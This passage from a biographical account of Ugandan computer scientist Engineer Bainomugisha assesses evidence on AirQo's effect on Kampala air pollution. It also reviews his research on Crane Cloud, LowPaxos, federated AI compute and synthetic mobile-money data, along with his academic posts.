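These figures are weak evidence of how much pollution has fallen. The report of Barirega's remarks does not specify whether the old and new readings came from the same place, time of year or kind of instrument. The size of the fall also depends on the starting point. The reference monitor in the 2022 dataset, which stood at an institution with paved roads and trees, averaged 37, while slides by Kutesakwe of NEMA cite 55 to 60 for Kampala in 2022. A reading of 28 is a modest fall from 37 but about half of 55 to 60. Both 28 and the national average of 35 are still above Uganda's annual limit of 25.

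Barirega himself cautions that the country has too few monitors for a definitive picture, and Bainomugisha warns against celebrating too early. Tenywa reports that AirQo's data shows some local and seasonal improvements, but found no published locations, monitoring periods or changes in PM2.5 that would show a sustained fall across the city. *A Scoping Review of Trends in Atmospheric Pollution Research in Uganda (1990–2025)* found too little long-term monitoring with reference instruments to judge trends over several years.

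Dust makes low-cost monitors read low, as the AirQo team had seen in Kampala, so readings from an ageing network can fall even when the air is no cleaner. AirQo has been running long enough to attempt a convincing test of whether the air has become cleaner. Such a test would compare the same sites in the same months over several years, allow for differences in rainfall, and keep reference monitors beside some of the low-cost ones throughout.

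So far, the case for AirQo's impact is that it has provided better information and played a part in the regulations. It is reasonable to hope for cleaner air as a result, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

### Open data and public pressure

Bainomugisha wants public pressure to turn air quality measurements into action. He told Tenywa that citizens need information "so they can demand accountability from a responsive Government" and push for the money to fight pollution. He also wants people to change their own habits, such as burning waste.

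Tenywa's article includes a case that challenges this view. Maria Namutebi, a mother of two, lives near an AirQo sensor in Kawempe, a part of Kampala, and becomes short of breath when the air is bad. She knew about the pollution before any device confirmed it, and she has to go out to earn a living whatever the reading. She can use the information to argue her case to officials, but they do not have to respond. A rule requiring them to respond would probably help her more than another sensor.

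In the World Economic Forum article, Bainomugisha and colleagues describe an earlier obstacle, that many people have no data to support their arguments. In 2024, 36 per cent of countries had no air quality monitoring. Some governments that do monitor air quality keep the readings private, sometimes for fear of deterring investors and tourists. Some sensor companies do not let customers own the data from devices they have bought. When one funder asked companies about their policies, about 30 per cent changed them.

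The article sets out five principles from the Forum's Global Future Council on Clean Air:

1. Monitor places that lack data, keep the monitoring going, and plan for open data from the start.
2. Buy equipment whose owners also own the data and may publish it wherever they choose.
3. Check the quality of the data and share it openly.
4. Use common formats, so that people can combine data from different sources.
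5. Turn the data into action against pollution.

The second principle is the most practical, because a funder or city could write it into a purchase contract now. The fifth is the hardest, and the article's evidence for it is thin. The article maintains that air often improves significantly once monitoring data is public. But governments that publish their readings may be the ones already inclined to act, in which case the improvement would be due to their other policies. The Ugandan example shows that data contributed to regulations, but not that the air got cleaner. The article credits similar work in Nairobi with "measurable improvements in air quality" but gives no measurements. It does accept the right standard, that the ultimate measure of success is "whether the air gets cleaner".

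### The Earthshot Prize

In October 2026 AirQo became one of 15 finalists for the Earthshot Prize, an environmental award that Prince William founded in 2020. It competed in Clean Our Air, one of the prize's five categories. Bainomugisha said the recognition would help AirQo expand, support engineers and officials in African cities, and turn reliable air quality data into "a public good".

AirQo lost the Clean Our Air award to Mahindra Last Mile Mobility, an Indian maker of electric three-wheelers, at the ceremony in Mumbai on 17 November, according to The Earthshot Prize's *Mumbai 2026* (2026). Each of the five winners received £1 million. As a finalist, AirQo was still due to receive help with expanding its open-source data platform, making the case to investors, and finding partners among governments, funders and technology companies.

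## Cloud computing, language technology, teaching and college leadership, to 2026

AirQo's engineers had to design around power cuts and patchy phone signals. Bainomugisha's cloud computing research deals with the same problems for people who write and use online software. Its main product is Crane Cloud, an open-source platform for running applications, which he built with Alex Mwotil and others at Makerere.

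### Crane Cloud

Cloud providers such as Amazon rent out computers over the internet, so developers can run applications without owning a server. In *Crane Cloud*, Bainomugisha and Mwotil (2022) write that the big providers assume steady power and good connections, both in their data centres and among their users. They cite research showing that 98.4 per cent of the popular providers' data centres are outside Africa. A message from an African user can take over 250 milliseconds to reach a server in Europe or North America and return, compared with about 70 for a nearby server. Bainomugisha and Mwotil estimate that almost 70 per cent of the content Africans use comes from overseas, while the project's page, Makerere University's *Crane Cloud*, gives 90 per cent.

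Their main example is a system that diagnoses cassava diseases from farmers' phone photographs. Its training images total more than 300 gigabytes, which can take a day or several days to upload on a slow connection. Uploading them once over the phone network would cost about $2,100 at the average African mobile data price they cite, $7.04 a gigabyte.

Large companies often deal with bad connections by releasing cut-down apps such as Facebook Lite. Bainomugisha and Mwotil object that this leaves each developer to solve the same problem separately, and they want the platform to solve it for all of them. While in Brussels, Bainomugisha had taken the same view of phones and wanted the programming language to handle changing conditions.

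A developer uses Crane Cloud like this:

1. The developer packs the application into a container, a bundle of the program and the libraries and settings it needs.
2. The developer uploads the container's image, the file from which a server can start it, to Crane Cloud's registry.
3. On a web portal, the developer enters a name for the application, the image's address and the port on which the program listens.
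4. Crane Cloud starts the application and sets up access from the internet.
5. Kubernetes, the widely used open-source program underneath Crane Cloud, keeps it running and replaces copies that fail.

Containers also make it easier to change providers. An application written for Amazon's cloud may not work on IBM's without major changes, because each company has its own tools. Crane Cloud runs the same software layer on a commercial provider's machines or a university's own servers, so a container built once can run on either. Its registry copies images to every cluster (group of servers), so the new location already has the file it needs.

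This has limits. A Linux container needs a Linux server, and an application that depends on one company's machine-learning tools will still depend on them after the move. Data such as the 300 gigabytes of cassava photographs is also much harder to move than the program that uses it.

Splitting an application between clouds could help it comply with laws that require data to stay in a country. Bainomugisha and Mwotil suggest storing the cassava data in the country and running the diagnosis on a foreign cloud. That would satisfy a local storage requirement, but the foreign server would still have to receive some data to make the diagnosis. The arrangement might break a law that also requires local processing.

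#### Scarce bandwidth and power cuts

The local registry is Crane Cloud's most practical answer to scarce bandwidth. Without one, a server starting an application may have to fetch the image from another continent. Bainomugisha and Mwotil estimate that a 10-gigabyte image would take close to 12 minutes to download over a link of 2 megabits per second. The correct figure is about 11 hours, which makes the case for a local copy much stronger than they suggest.

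The design relies on copies in several places to keep applications running through power cuts. If a developer asks for three copies of an application on three clusters and one cluster loses power, the other two keep serving users, and the platform should start a replacement on whichever of them it can reach at the lowest network cost.

The 2022 prototype did not do all of this. Bainomugisha and Mwotil list manual placement and copying among the portal's functions. In the abstract they describe Crane Cloud as resilient to network splits, in which groups of servers lose contact with each other, but later in the paper they call this resilience an ongoing area of research. The prototype made it easier to recover from a failure, but it could not yet handle every failure without help.

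They tested the platform by running the cassava application on both Crane Cloud and Amazon's cloud. A program imitated one user uploading photographs over 2G, 3G, 4G and Wi-Fi. In the 14 comparisons that produced results, Crane Cloud completed every request and the Amazon version completed 89.64 per cent. Two further tests, with ten photographs at a time over 2G, produced no results on either cloud.

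Crane Cloud's median response time was shorter than the Amazon version's in nine of the 14 comparisons, so the abstract overstates the result when it reports lower response times on Crane Cloud. With ten photographs at a time over 3G, Crane Cloud took 27 seconds and the Amazon version took 64. But with 20 uploads of a single photograph over 3G, Crane Cloud took 107 seconds and the Amazon version took 31, perhaps because of congestion or a busy server. The paper gives no specifications for the two servers, so the results do not show how much of the difference came from distance and how much from the machines. The test also did not include a power cut.

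Students and developers use Crane Cloud to run applications and to learn cloud computing. The learning may matter as much as the hosting, since Makerere University cites the lack of local examples for training as one reason for the project.

### LowPaxos

Copies of an application are useful only if they hold the same data. If two servers lose contact and each accepts a different change to the same record, someone must later decide which change to keep. A consensus protocol prevents this by requiring a majority of servers to accept each change. With five servers, any three can continue, but two that lose contact with the rest must stop accepting changes.

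In most such protocols one server, the leader, proposes each change and waits for a majority to reply. With five servers, the leader counts itself and needs two more replies. In an invented example, a leader whose round trips to the other four take 10, 20, 150 and 200 milliseconds has its majority after 20 milliseconds, while one whose round trips take 150, 180, 200 and 220 milliseconds has to wait 180.

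The usual protocols for keeping servers in agreement treat all servers as equally fit to lead. Mwotil, Anderson and colleagues, with Bainomugisha as last author, ran one such protocol, Paxos, for about a day on servers in five African cities (*LowPaxos*, 2024). Requests took about 72 milliseconds at the best times, but some took as long as 8,500.

LowPaxos chooses a leader among servers by performance. Each server calculates a score from the speed, delay and message loss of its connections to the others, along with its own processing power and availability. The operator decides how much each factor counts. A candidate becomes leader if a majority of servers find that its score is higher than their own. The others then monitor the leader's score and hold another election if it drops too far. Flute, Bainomugisha's programming language for phones, had likewise changed which code it ran when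 conditions changed.

In a test with 10,000 requests across the five cities, LowPaxos averaged about 25 milliseconds in its best case. EPaxos, which has no fixed leader, averaged 60, and MultiPaxos, which keeps one leader but does not look for the best one, averaged 135.

LowPaxos's gain comes almost entirely from the choice of leader. On identical machines with identical connections, it was no faster than the other two. When all three had good leaders in the African test, they performed about equally well. Elections also cause short delays. On a stable network, an operator could probably get most of the benefit by picking a good leader by hand, so LowPaxos is worth its extra complexity mainly where conditions keep changing.

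### Sharing computers for AI research

Bainomugisha next proposed that universities share computers across borders. *Towards a Federated AI Compute for Low-resource Settings* (Mwotil, Ndubuisi-Obi et al., 2025) describes African researchers who depend on either their own institutions' limited machines or distant platforms on other continents. High costs and unpredictable connections make it hard for any one institution to build its own facility. The paper's five authors, including Bainomugisha, are from Makerere and the University of Washington.

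The team proposes a federated testbed in which institutions would pool their machines under common administration. Researchers would use it for AI and for designing network protocols. It would run over the national research and education networks, the organisations that connect a country's universities to each other and to the internet. The team had already been measuring connections across the continent.

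The abstract sets out five design considerations:

- adaptive operation
- "Ubuntu spirit", after the African ethic of mutual support
- replicability
- simplified operations
- management features

The paper gives no test results or costs, so it is best read as a design. It is too early to judge whether the pool would be cheaper than renting machines from a commercial cloud.

The project grew out of earlier work on a testbed called PATIO. *Towards A Federated African Networking and Distributed Systems Research Testbed* (Ndubuisi-Obi, 2024) lists Bainomugisha on the research team. The slides describe African internet connections as lacking resilience and the continent as unprepared for AI workloads. PATIO would operate as a research network in its own right, with a central core and controller and measuring devices at many sites. It would also keep content close to users, as commercial content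 delivery networks do. The plan had started with internet measurement, but the 2025 paper made AI computing the priority.

Pooling can put idle machines to use and give a small university occasional access to a powerful one, but the pool has only the processors its members own. Network speed also limits it. At 10 megabits per second, the Wi-Fi speed in the Crane Cloud test, the 300 gigabytes of cassava images would take almost three days to reach another university. The pool would probably work best for jobs with small datasets, or where researchers can send the program to the data.

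Others have since taken up the same problem. Uganda's science minister, Monica Musenero, launched a National AI Research Cloud at Makerere on 13 March 2026, according to TechAfrica News (2026). Pathogen Economy Labs ran the programme behind it with two Makerere partners, Marconi Lab and the Mak AI Centre. RENU, Uganda's research and education network, expects the cloud to grow into a platform for government, universities and startups. In July, Korir, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) called for regionally shared scientific computing, and funding for it, in *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa*. Their recommendation is close to the 2025 proposal by Bainomugisha and his co-authors, but neither the paper nor the Makerere launch is evidence that anyone has built the federation proposed in 2025.

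### Simulating mobile money

Bainomugisha also works on fraud in mobile money, which lets people store and send money through a phone account. Researchers need transaction records to train fraud detectors, but companies cannot freely share their customers' records. Fraud is also rare, so even a large set of real records contains few examples.

MoMTSim, a 2024 simulator that Denish Azamuke developed under the supervision of Bainomugisha and Marriette Katarahweire, produces artificial mobile money records. It contains software clients, merchants and banks that transact with each other. The researchers adjust the behaviour of these simulated parties until the totals and averages resemble those of a real dataset. In June 2025 they published a labelled set of simulated transactions, described in *A labeled synthetic mobile money transaction dataset* (Azamuke, Katarahweire and Bainomugisha, 2025).

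Even totals and averages can reveal something about the people behind them. *MoMTSimDP* (Azamuke, Katarahweire and Bainomugisha, 2025) therefore added differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the output. The researchers add random noise to the statistics before the simulator receives them. The guarantee's parameters, (1.0, 10⁻⁶), mean roughly that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7, plus an extra allowance of one in a million.

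The noise added for privacy made the synthetic data only slightly less accurate. Azamuke (2025), in *Differentially private synthetic data generation for mobile money fraud detection*, reports a total error against the real data of 2.0010 without the privacy protection and 2.0070 with it, in simulations of 100,000 clients. These figures have no everyday unit, so the gap between them is more informative than their size.

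The two better types of fraud detector reached an AUC of at least 0.79, meaning that, given one fraudulent and one legitimate transaction, they rate the fraudulent one as more suspicious at least 79 per cent of the time. Random guessing would achieve 50 per cent. AUC does not measure how many honest customers a detector would flag, and because fraud is so rare, false alarms could easily outnumber real cases. A detector trained on simulated fraud may also miss a scam that the simulator's designers did not think of.

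### Sunbird AI

Bainomugisha co-founded Sunbird AI, a non-profit that builds and deploys AI systems for social purposes, including technology for Ugandan languages. Sunbird AI's biography of him calls him a founding director, and Applied Machine Learning Days, an AI conference, lists him as a co-founder. Neither source credits him with designing Sunbird AI's language systems, so his role in them may be mainly that of a director.

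### Teaching and public views

In his profile for The Conversation, Bainomugisha writes that he wants computer science education to be "of sufficient breadth and depth, practical and fast enough". He does not explain "fast enough" there, and it could mean courses that students finish sooner or courses that keep up with the field.

In March 2024 Bainomugisha co-authored *Computer Science Education in Selected Countries from Sub-Saharan Africa* in Inroads, a magazine on computing education. He also worked on PAMOJA, a set of software components for building programs that process formal languages. A 2021 article presented PAMOJA, and a 2023 article covered its use in teaching. A shorter article in 2020 dealt with training software engineering researchers in Africa, using as its example BRIGHT, the Swedish-backed project that also supported AirQo's early years. Another short article, in 2021,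 dealt with research networks in East Africa.

He also continued to work on programming languages. Plascua, from 2022, supports programs that keep checking a user's identity after login, a problem similar to the one Flute addressed.

He has publicly said that unreliable power and slow connections should not keep African developers from using the cloud. He and Mwotil want local infrastructure without being cut off from foreign providers, and Crane Cloud uses both.

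His writing on the dangers of technology is mostly about risks in particular projects, such as the possible harms of AirQo's data and the privacy of mobile-money records. The Crane Cloud paper discusses laws on where data may be kept, but it takes no position on how governments should regulate AI or on the risks of more advanced systems.

### Academic posts and conference roles

At Makerere, Bainomugisha was an associate professor and chair of computer science before he became a full professor. The date of the promotion is unclear. He is "Prof." in Azamuke's thesis abstract of 14 November 2025, but Makerere University's *CoCIS Leadership* page still listed him as an associate professor and head of computer science in March 2026. The page may have been out of date. Data.org and the World Economic Forum describe him as professor and chair.

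Bainomugisha next became Principal of CoCIS. Tonny Oyana, who had held the post for more than eight years, handed over to Peter Nabende on 7 August 2026, according to Makerere University's *Nabende Takes Over as Acting CoCIS Principal as Oyana Ends Eight-Year Tenure* (2026). Nabende was to act as Principal while the university looked for a permanent successor. By 25 November the department's page at Makerere University named Bainomugisha as Principal, so he took the post between those dates.

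The job covers academic affairs, administration, research and partnerships. Makerere University's *CoCIS Newsletter* (2026) lists 2,572 students and 87 academic staff at the college, or about 30 students for each academic. The college owed about 1.8 billion shillings when Oyana arrived in 2017 and had nearly $700,000 in grant reserves when he left. It had produced 66 PhD graduates since 2010, including a record 13 in the previous year, and in June the Vice Chancellor urged staff to train more. At the August handover, the university's auditors asked the new leadership to tighten controls on procurement, finance and assets.

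The website of the International Conference on Software Engineering, one of the field's main meetings, lists Bainomugisha as co-chair of its 2025 Symposium on Software Engineering in the Global South and as a member of the programme committee for its doctoral symposium. The federated computing paper and MoMTSimDP both appeared at the symposium he co-chaired, in Ottawa on 3 May 2025.
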